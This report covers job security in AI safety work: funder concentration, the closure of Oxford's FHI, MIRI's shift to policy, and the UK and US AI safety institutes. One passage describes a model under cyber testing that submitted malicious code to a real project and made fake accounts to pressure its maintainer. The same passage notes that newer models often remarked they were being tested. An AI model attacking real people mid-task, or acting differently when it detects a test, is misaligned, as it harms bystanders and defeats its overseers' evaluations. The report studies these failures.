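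Coefficient's 226 public grants in the area averaged about $1.8 million, but some were far larger. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient gave $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be deceiving their users. No other funder on the 2025 list could easily have replaced that grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave a total of about $34 million to 89 organisations that year, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

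Grants in this field commonly run for one to three years, so a nonprofit has to persuade its main donor to renew every couple of years. An employee hired halfway through a two-year grant has about a year of assured pay, even with a permanent contract.

A donor can also leave for reasons unrelated to a grantee's performance. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several subjects, including the possible sentience and welfare of AI systems. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, Open Philanthropy acknowledged the resulting gaps and asked other donors to support areas and organisations that Good Ventures was not well placed to fund. It could typically offer those donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the grants Good Ventures would otherwise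 make at the margin.

If that estimate is right, some organisations left out were doing better work than some that still had funding. A grantee in this position can't win the money back with better results, and has to find a donor with different preferences. A few donors now support work on AI welfare, including the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, which has a fund for digital minds, and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic. But Macroscopic gave about $30 million to all its AI safety work in 2025, so it could not replace Coefficient for many grantees.

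### A nonprofit with ten staff

Suppose a nonprofit has ten staff and each post costs $150,000 a year, including rent and other overheads. It spends $125,000 a month and takes in the same amount, 70% of it from one donor. It has $1,125,000 in reserves, enough to cover nine months' spending.

If the main donor stops paying, the organisation still receives 30% of its usual income. It draws $87,500 a month from its reserves, which last almost thirteen months instead of nine. In general, the runway is the reserves, measured in months of spending, divided by the share of income lost (9 ÷ 0.7 = 12.9).

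| What happens | Monthly shortfall | Months until the money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Main donor stops, others continue | $87,500 | 12.9 |
| The same, with $250,000 held back for notice pay and closing costs | $87,500 | 10 |
| All donors stop | $125,000 | 9 |
| Main donor stops, director cuts to five posts at once | $25,000 | 45 |
| Main donor stops, director cuts to five posts after six months | $25,000 after the cut | 30 |
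| Main donor goes bankrupt and the estate recovers a year of its grants | $87,500 | Less than 1 |

Ten months may not be enough time to find a new donor, because funders make decisions on their own schedules. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rounds closed between April and July, with recommendations due from September to November. If the nonprofit lost its donor in August and the fund kept to the same schedule the next year, the earliest answer would come thirteen months later, after the money ran out. Funders with faster processes can shorten the wait. One new programme, Lightcone Commons, plans four rounds a year.

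The director also has to decide when to cut staff. Waiting six months gives five people another six months of pay and a chance that a new donor saves their jobs. If no donor appears, the other five lose fifteen months of pay because of the delay. Directors who expect to find new money will understandably wait, and their staff may not learn how serious the problem is until most of the reserves are gone.

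The clawback is by far the worst case. Repaying a year of the main donor's grants, $1,050,000, would leave this organisation with $75,000. Even settling for half the claim would cut the runway to about seven months. Ordinary reserves give much less protection against a bankrupt donor whose estate seeks to recover past grants than against a donor who stops giving.

### University researchers

The FTX collapse also affected university researchers who rely on grants, or "soft money". ABI (2023), an association for bankruptcy professionals, summarised a Reuters report that some researchers at leading universities never received the funds they were promised, while others were trying to repay grants before a court could order them to. Stanford decided to return its gifts from FTX, which were mainly for pandemic research. The gifts came to about $5.5 million, according to a lawsuit reported by Fortune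 (2023). A rich university can repay such a sum without closing, but that does little to protect a researcher whose post depended on the grant.

The US government is a much larger funder of university research, and it has become less reliable. In the spring of 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's academic computer science, cancelled more than a thousand grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation. Courts later restored some. Federal grants normally reimburse a university's costs as they arise, so a cancellation stops payment for future work but, unlike an FTX clawback, does not usually mean returning last year's salaries. But a researcher with two years left on a grant can suddenly have a job only for as long as the department is willing to pay for it.

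The problems continued less visibly in 2026. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that lawmakers questioned the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, in July about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants. Kratsios said he wasn't aware of the details. If a researcher's contract runs out before a delayed grant arrives, the job can end just as it would if the grant were cancelled, without anyone having to announce a termination.

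Total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. The administration has also proposed a rule that would let political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, choose which proposals get money. It has promised $5 billion for AI in science, but that money will come out of the budgets of the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and is meant to speed up research with AI. A group that studies how AI systems fail might win some of it by describing its work differently, but can't rely on it.

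Federal funding cuts have probably affected AI safety less than most sciences, because philanthropists pay for a good deal of academic safety work. Schmidt Sciences, for example, gave about $10 million in 27 grants in 2025. But when a professor loses federal money and turns to these funders, the group then depends on the same few donors as the nonprofits. A university can also close a centre for reasons other than money, as Oxford did with the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

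### The new money from AI companies

Much more money may be on its way. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company, worth $112 billion at the price set for its November 2026 stock market listing (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the company's opening valuation of $1.5 trillion. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, holds $167 billion and is now the largest charity in the United States (Slashdot, *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026).

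These sums are very large compared with the field's needs. If the Anthropic founders gave 1% of their pledge to AI safety each year, they would give $1.1 billion a year, about twice what all the listed funders combined gave in 2025.

There are good reasons not to hire in expectation of this money yet. The founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and its value moves with the share price. Anthropic will match its employees' gifts, in some cases three to one, but Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Charities working on global health and animal welfare are also hoping for the same money.

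The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, but AI resilience is one of several programmes, and it covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, such as arts and news organisations. The *AI safety funder bulletin* guesses that about $250 million of the foundation's 2026 spending will go to AI safety, and lists only two full-time staff to distribute it. (Coefficient has 70.) Two people can't assess hundreds of small applications, so large grants to established organisations seem more likely.

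The bulletin's estimates for 2026 total about $1.78 billion, more than three times the 2025 figure. Coefficient's share would fall from 72% to 56%, and Longview and the OpenAI Foundation would together supply about a third. Coefficient's share may fall further, because the bulletin's estimate that it will give $1 billion to AI safety may be too high. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said that it will give away about $2 billion in total this year and that roughly half is going to global health charities. The other half has to cover everything else it supports, including subjects unrelated to AI.

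One way to measure funding concentration is to calculate how many equal-sized funders would be just as concentrated, by dividing 1 by the sum of the squares of each funder's share. For 2025 the number is 1.8. For 2026 it is 2.6 on the bulletin's figures, or 3.7 if Coefficient gives $500 million to AI safety instead of $1 billion. So the field's funding is becoming less concentrated, though it still depends on few funders.

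Several of the new funders may lose money at the same time. TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Coefficient's fortune came from Facebook, but the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees all hold shares in AI companies. Even if a nonprofit had grants from each of these sources, a fall in AI share prices could reduce most of its income at once.

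Relying on several donors who all hold AI shares is still better than relying on a single donor. Suppose the ten-person nonprofit replaces its main donor with three such donors, and a market crash leads each of them to halve its giving. The organisation loses 35% of its income, and its reserves last almost 26 months. If all three stop completely, its reserves last 12.9 months, as before. Having three donors mainly removes the risk that one foundation's change of mind ends ten jobs, but it adds the risk that a bad year for AI shares forces many safety nonprofits to look for replacement donors in the same few months.

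## Why have long-standing AI risk institutes closed or changed course?

Two of the oldest organisations working on AI risk lost researchers in 2024 while they still had money. In April, Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), founded in 2005. At the end of June, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, parted with its most theoretical research team after deciding to focus on persuading governments to halt the development of advanced AI. No funder forced either decision, so larger reserves or a wider range of donors would probably not have saved these jobs.

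### An institute that could not spend its grant

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) with enough money for three years. Anders Sandberg (2024), one of its first researchers, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in its early years FHI had only three paid researchers besides the director, and that they sometimes took on less relevant projects to cover costs.

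Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a bestselling 2014 book about AI that surpasses human intelligence, brought in new donors. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was the largest that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, had ever received. Just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff.

But a large part of the £13.3 million went unspent. FHI relied on the faculty to process its appointments, and the faculty had too few administrators to keep up. From 2020 the faculty also froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Getting one small grant into FHI's account took 308 emails, after both the funder and the university had approved it. Jan Kulveit led an FHI project that forecast the spread of Covid-19, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay for its expansion. Tom Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity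 Institute* (2024) that accepting the money proved too difficult, partly because Kulveit wanted to hire software engineers from outside the university.

A hiring freeze does more damage to an institute that uses short contracts. FHI chose to use contracts of two or three years. Sandberg explains that firing people at Oxford is "basically impossible", so short contracts let the institute take a chance on unusual candidates and keep only those who worked out. It offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them. That system works only if the institute can replace the people who leave. If an institute had 40 people on first contracts of three years, kept 30% of them and replaced no one, it would shrink, without firing anyone, to 12 people after three years.

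The actual decline was less regular, because the faculty allowed occasional hires after negotiation and one large team left together in 2021. Ough found that the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level by June 2022. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024.

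### Oxford's reasons

Oxford has never explained its decision to close FHI in detail. A spokesperson quoted in the Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* (2024) said that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and decided on closure after doing so. Bostrom told Ough that the university gave him a more specific reason, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

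Most of the other evidence comes from former FHI staff, who have an obvious interest in blaming the faculty. All the former staff Ough spoke to believed that the freezes were meant to restrict their work. The hiring freeze may have started for a more innocent reason, since Oxford paused recruitment generally when the pandemic hit. But a former FHI researcher has pointed out that the Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same faculty and later shared a building with FHI, could still recruit long after FHI could not.

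The faculty had some cause for complaint. FHI had grown larger than the faculty, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. Its staff travelled without risk assessments and once left the faculty paying the monthly charges on a guest's SIM card. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to help run the institute, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021, he told Bostrom that FHI had suffered because Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg largely accepts the criticism, writing that "we did not invest enough in university politics".

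In January 2023, an offensive email about race that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and concluded that August that he did not hold racist views. The university told Bostrom that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The email can't have been the original cause, because the freeze began more than two years earlier, but the suspension probably made FHI harder to save. Bostrom could not contact his colleagues for months, and the university would not discuss FHI's future with them because it regarded this as a matter for the director.

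Senior staff at the Future of Humanity Institute had several plans to save it. One was for Bostrom to keep control of research and hand management to a chief executive. Others were to move the institute to the physics faculty or one of Oxford's colleges, or to leave the university. But staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

FHI's largest team, the Governance of AI Program, left in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Its members stayed together under the new employer and kept the same purpose.

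### How FHI's staff found out

FHI's staff had plenty of informal warning. In 2019 they listed possible threats to the institute in a shared document and voted on them. Many suggested some form of "administrative headwinds", and a few named a hiring freeze, according to Ough's book chapter *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025). One of the more popular entries was the risk that too much of FHI's research would stay in private documents. The hiring freeze began more than three years before FHI closed.

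Formal notice was shorter and seems to have reached people unevenly. Sandberg writes that the faculty announced the non-renewals in late 2023, which would have given staff about four to six months. But Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, told Ough that he learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker, who also told him he would need to return his computer.

The best-known researchers stayed in the field. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center, a research institute in Stockholm, and Stuart Armstrong co-founded a start-up that is trying to build safe AI. By 2025 Toby Ord and Fin Moorhouse were working at Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit with no ties to the university. Bostrom resigned from Oxford, according to the Guardian's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* (2024). The junior researchers who left during the freeze are harder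 to trace, though Sandberg says they have "gone on to great things".

Within four months of FHI's closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with an entirely new staff and a promise of "big-picture thinking" about AI. The university's continued interest in the subject had not made jobs at FHI secure.

The Global Priorities Institute, which studied how to do the most good, closed at the end of July 2025 after seven years, although it had got on better with the faculty. Its closing statement gives no reason. In November 2024 Ough had cited it as a comparable body that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. Its work was more conventional, and its researchers published widely in peer-reviewed journals. Open Philanthropy had also supported it, with two grants totalling about £2.4 million on top of earlier funding in February 2023.

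### MIRI's changes of plan

No university oversees MIRI, and its own leaders ended the work they had hired people to do. It has a long history of changing course. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment.

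From about 2006, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) mainly built communities of people interested in rationality and existential risk. In 2013 it took up Agent Foundations, a mathematical research programme on what it means for a system to have goals and to reason about a world that it is part of. It shifted its main effort to research that needed more engineering in 2017, and to policy and communications in 2023. MIRI changed direction five times in 23 years, so a new recruit could expect a change every four or five years.

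The engineering programme ended because its leaders thought it had failed. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the programme had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. For the next two years MIRI supported both the programme and Agent Foundations on a smaller scale while it looked for a better plan.

Bourgon, who became chief executive in 2023, gives two reasons for the plan MIRI settled on. The first is that MIRI had become less hopeful that a technical solution would arrive in time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some MIRI researchers had expected, which made it seem more plausible that AI could become catastrophically dangerous with few or no further algorithmic breakthroughs. In a poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median forecast of nine years until AGI.

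The second reason is that the public and politicians were more receptive than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs in TIME magazine, and the article was the site's most-read page for a week. Later that year Bourgon attended a Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. Bourgon still thought the new plan, policy work, was very unlikely to succeed, but he thought every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to.

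MIRI's 2024 communications strategy states the resulting objective, which is to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide.

### What happened to the researchers

In January 2024 Bourgon wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment research and expanding the research team. A member of the Agent Foundations team who relied on this would have underestimated the risk to their job. According to Harlan Stewart's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI was by then hiring writers and setting up a team to research the technical side of AI regulation. It hoped to expand that team from two people to between five and eight by the end of the year.

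MIRI announced in its June newsletter that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and "sponsored" the team, no longer expected this type of work to produce significant results in the time left. The leadership decided against giving the team a different focus or keeping it as a self-governing group under fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity lends its legal status and accounts to a project that raises its own money.

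In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Abram Demski wrote that engaging with the decision, and later applying for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He had been out of work for a little over a month and had no new funding yet.

Later in 2024, one of MIRI's communications staff said in reply to a forum question from Roko (2024) that MIRI was still doing some alignment research, "though much less than before".

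The team's departure was not a cost-cutting measure. MIRI's 2024 end-of-year update projected spending of $5.6 million in 2024 and between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025, depending mostly on how many people it hired. MIRI had $16 million in reserves, which it expected to last just over two years. (McAleese's estimate that the new MIRI had only five full-time equivalents looks too low, since the 2025 budget would come to at least $1.3 million for each of them.)

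The new strategy made MIRI's income less predictable. Large donations in 2020 and 2021 had allowed it to go without a formal fundraiser since 2019, but at the end of 2024 it described its funding position as much more uncertain than in recent years, and it held a fundraiser in 2025. One reader commenting on the appeal asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets for the past several years, noting that it had kept most of its work private for fear of spreading dangerous ideas. The reader thought this secrecy might be reasonable when asking a few large donors for money, but a poor way to raise it from the public. MIRI was still following the new plan in mid-2026. Its *Announcing* (2026) describes AI StopWatch, a daily news commentary that also covers subjects such as jobs and privacy in the hope that readers who come for those will take an interest in the long-term risks.

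### Projects that outgrow their parent

A team can also leave an institute because it is doing well. By 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contained two groups with little in common. One worked on the theory of alignment, and the other, ARC Evals, tested whether new models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves to other computers. In September 2023 ARC announced that ARC Evals would become a separate nonprofit, and in December the group took the name METR. Beth Barnes, who had led the group at ARC, continued to lead it. The staff had a few months to prepare for the change of employer, and they kept their team and their work.

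Ought, a nonprofit, made a bigger change the same autumn. It had studied how to divide complicated reasoning into steps that people could check, and had built Elicit, a tool for finding and summarising scientific papers. Elicit became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose, and raised $9 million from investors. Its staff now depended on customers instead of a handful of donors. Customers pay for a better research tool whether or not it makes AI safer, so someone who had joined Ought to work on alignment had to consider whether they still wanted the job.

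These cases differ a good deal in how much time they gave people to react.

| What ended or moved the work | Case | First clear sign | Time until it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host institution withdrew its support | FHI | Freeze on hiring and fundraising, 2020 | More than three years, with perhaps four to six months' formal notice |
| Leaders decided that the research had failed | MIRI's engineering programme | Soares's statement, December 2020 | Gradual, through 2021 and 2022 |
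| Leaders decided that the research would take too long | MIRI's Agent Foundations team | Strategy update, January 2024 | Less than six months |
| The project outgrew its parent | METR | ARC's announcement, September 2023 | About three months, and staff kept their posts |

Staff had the least warning of job losses at the organisation whose accounts looked healthiest. A university has to wait for contracts to expire, but two senior people at a small nonprofit can change their minds about a research programme in a few months, with no sign of trouble in its finances.

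### Stopping work that seems hopeless

There is a strong case that MIRI behaved well. Its donors gave money to reduce the risk from AI, and its leaders no longer believed that Agent Foundations would do so in time. If they had continued to fund it, they would have been using those donations, and several people's working lives, on something they privately considered futile. MIRI also admitted that its plan had failed, which many organisations never do. Even Sandberg, who was sad to see FHI go, took some comfort that it "did not live past its time", because institutions can lose their mission and keep using resources that others need.

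Some people close to MIRI doubted that its leaders were right. In a note to Bourgon's update, one colleague disagreed with the new priorities and argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. The colleague thought technical arguments aimed at AI companies and governments' scientific advisers were scarcer than public campaigning, and expected influencing the companies to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years.

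A reader of the June newsletter asked why MIRI, which wants a halt to AI development so that humanity has time to solve alignment, would part with people who were trying to solve it. A MIRI employee replied that the organisation still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it themselves. The employee personally thought it was better for the programme to exist than not. This position is consistent, but it means someone else would have to fund the programme. A long halt would make slow theoretical work more valuable, but by then its specialists might have taken other jobs.

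The specialists themselves are hurt most. An expert in the mathematics of idealised agents can't easily become a press officer or a policy analyst, so MIRI's new vacancies were not much use to these specialists. Very few other organisations employ people to do this kind of theory.

Independence does have advantages. Another reader drafted an open letter against the decision but dropped it after talking to the team. This reader came to think the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agenda than staying in an organisation that saw no hope in their work.

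But MIRI could have accepted that argument and still made the move easier. Paying five researchers for a year at, say, $200,000 each would have cost $1 million, a sixteenth of the reserves it reported that December. Fiscal sponsorship would have cost less and given the team a legal entity to operate under while it looked for donors. Instead, the reader who had drafted the letter was trying to arrange a sponsor in the weeks before the team left. At that point the team had not yet settled on a leader or a shared agenda, both of which METR's staff had when they left ARC.

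## What happened to the UK and US AI safety institutes after their renaming?

Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, and neither has closed. UK AISI kept its funding, hired more people and continued to study alignment. The US institute also kept its budget, but by November 2026 it had no permanent director and had published very little for months. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to the White House.

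### How the institutes began

UK AISI began as a taskforce to study large AI models, for which the British government promised £100 million in April 2023. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, the month of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, assigned it to test advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and share information with governments, companies and the public. Its tests were to cover dangerous capabilities (such as help with cyberattacks), effects on society, the security of the systems themselves and loss of human control.

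The UK institute is a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and began without a statutory basis. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, the Labour government's technology secretary, said he would legislate to make it an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not manage from day to day. The government had not introduced the bill by the end of 2025.

The US institute also began with an executive decision. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Biden had just signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The department put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards.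 Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on the order at the White House, became its first director in February 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before release.

### Britain swaps "safety" for "security"

Kyle renamed the British institute on February 14, 2025, three days after an AI summit in Paris ended. Britain and the United States had declined to sign the summit's joint declaration. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team, shared with the Home Office, would study criminal uses of AI such as fraud and the production of child sexual abuse images.

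Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. This was mostly true, because the institute had always put much of its effort into testing for dangerous capabilities. It also kept studying AI's effects on society. Later in 2025, its researchers and their academic partners published an experiment with nearly 77,000 participants on how well chatbots can change people's political opinions. After the announcement, a specialist in algorithmic discrimination would have had good reason to look for another job, but most of the institute's staff would not.

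The UK institute had about 30 technical staff in spring 2024 and more than 100 by the end of 2025. It has advertised an annual budget of £66 million. This is consistent with *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, which puts the US institute's $10 million budget at about an eighth of the UK institute's.

The UK institute's leadership moved closer to the security services. By late 2025 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. But Ian Hogarth remained chair, and the chief scientist was Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

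### Alignment research under the new name

After "security" replaced "safety" in its name, UK AISI still studied AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, as well as what people do with AI. Its May 2025 research agenda included both alignment and control (keeping a system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong). In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers, with partners including Canada's institute, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

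The best recent evidence is an accident in July 2026, when the institute was testing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted, and in October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

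Its researchers replayed the scenario with changes to find out why the model had behaved this way. To test whether it took the target to be part of the exercise, they told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. When they asked the model about such an attack separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful, yet it still attacked while working on the task. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, which makes it hard to tell whether they behave better or are just better at detecting tests.

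This is alignment research by any reasonable definition, and the institute published it even though the incident happened during its own test. However, a routine cyber test prompted the work, and the publication doesn't show what share of the budget goes to alignment. A researcher with a purely theoretical programme might have found the new name less welcoming. Still, someone who joined in 2024 to study why models misbehave could have been doing the same job with more colleagues in October 2026.

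### The US institute in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived because the Commerce Department had set it up and had not reversed that decision, but it had lost the policy it was meant to carry out. Kelly left in early February and later joined Anthropic.

The administration then told federal agencies to dismiss probationary staff, who are mostly people in their first year or two in a post and have few rights of appeal. Axios reported in February that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 people. In early March, NIST dismissed 73. It isn't clear how many of them worked on AI, but an institute that had existed for 16 months would have had few staff past probation. Its staff worked for several weeks without knowing whether they would be dismissed.

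The purpose of the US institute's work changed before its name did. WIRED reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a revised agreement, which removed AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from the skills expected of them and added a request for work on reducing "ideological bias".

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. In a statement that Mitchell quotes, he complained that governments had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute was to evaluate AI systems and "enhance" American innovation while keeping the systems secure. It would still test for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also became the industry's main point of contact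 in government and took on assessing foreign models, especially Chinese ones.

Both renamings officially shifted the institutes' focus from bias towards national security and kept the testing of dangerous capabilities. Lutnick's version also gave the US institute an interest in the success of the industry it was testing. That alone did not stop its researchers from doing useful work. In September 2025, before a more serious disruption in 2026, the institute published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

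### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the institute, but he held the job for only four days. According to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*, the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk, a trade publication summarising a Washington Post report, says officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the Pentagon had responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

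In the Commerce Department's milder account, Burns was still being onboarded when the department decided to go in another direction and picked someone else. A correction at the end of Mitchell's article withdrew its original statement that Burns was leaving the institute. The two accounts can mostly be reconciled, since a person four days into a job can still be onboarding. They differ mainly on the motive, and the department offered no other explanation for changing its mind within a week.

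If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because of a former employer's quarrel with the government, not because of his own work. That is a problem for an institute that needs people who have built or tested large models, because most of them have worked at one of a few companies, any of which could fall out with an administration.

Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned on July 20, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, but the department's April statement had introduced Fall as the institute's next director without mentioning this. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, cited public reporting that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. Axios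 and other outlets described Fall's departure as a resignation, and he has not publicly clarified whether he was forced out.

Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks". Raman was still doing both jobs sixteen weeks later, when the Associated Press published its report.

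The institute's technical work continued throughout. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's newest models because of their hacking abilities, and lifted them about two weeks later. According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), Anthropic said at the time that the institute's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". The staff were therefore still testing some of the most powerful models in existence, but the public learned the result from the company whose product they had tested, because by then the institute was under orders to stop publishing.

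### The halt to published evaluations

The order to stop publishing came after Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026. In it, he directed the Treasury secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Trump also invited companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before a wider release.

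A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the executive order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The officials were worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The institute would continue evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order had assigned a new group to do what the institute was already doing.

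It can be reasonable to keep some results secret, since a detailed report on how a model broke into a protected network could help someone repeat the attack. But the institute could publish a model's overall scores and leave out the method, as testers of dangerous capabilities often do. Pausing every report goes well beyond what this risk justifies, unless the officials thought even the scores were sensitive.

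Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected within three weeks. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's new role, but asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the institute publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help researchers outside government, and that the institute's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. His defense of the institute's publications appealed to national competition, much as the administration had when it renamed the institute.

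Despite the halt, NIST published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on its website in July. The US institute had conducted the assessment with UK AISI and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. This exception may have been easy to approve, since the model was Chinese and a British agency was also involved.

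Khanna noted that the administration, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, had told the institute to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". The institute had reportedly stopped publishing that part of its findings. Khanna also asked why it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and requested answers by September 1.

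Researchers at the US institute kept their jobs but lost the right to publish. That was a change of purpose, and a larger change than any in Britain.

### Closer to the White House

By October 2026 the US institute had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change seems to have been part of a wider change in terminology, as Trump had signed an order telling the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. There is no sign that this second renaming by itself changed the institute's remit.

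A change in who manages the staff probably matters more. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the institute six months earlier, which would have been around when Burns was removed. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made it necessary to bring the institute's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

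The Associated Press reported in November that the institute's officials were informally answering to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect people still working there. The institute formally remained part of the Commerce Department, so its staff still had the same employer.

Supporters of the move argue that it could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because a small unit three levels down in the Commerce Department can easily have no say when the president's advisers discuss whether to release a model. Kratsios has also publicly supported a larger budget, telling a House hearing in July that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

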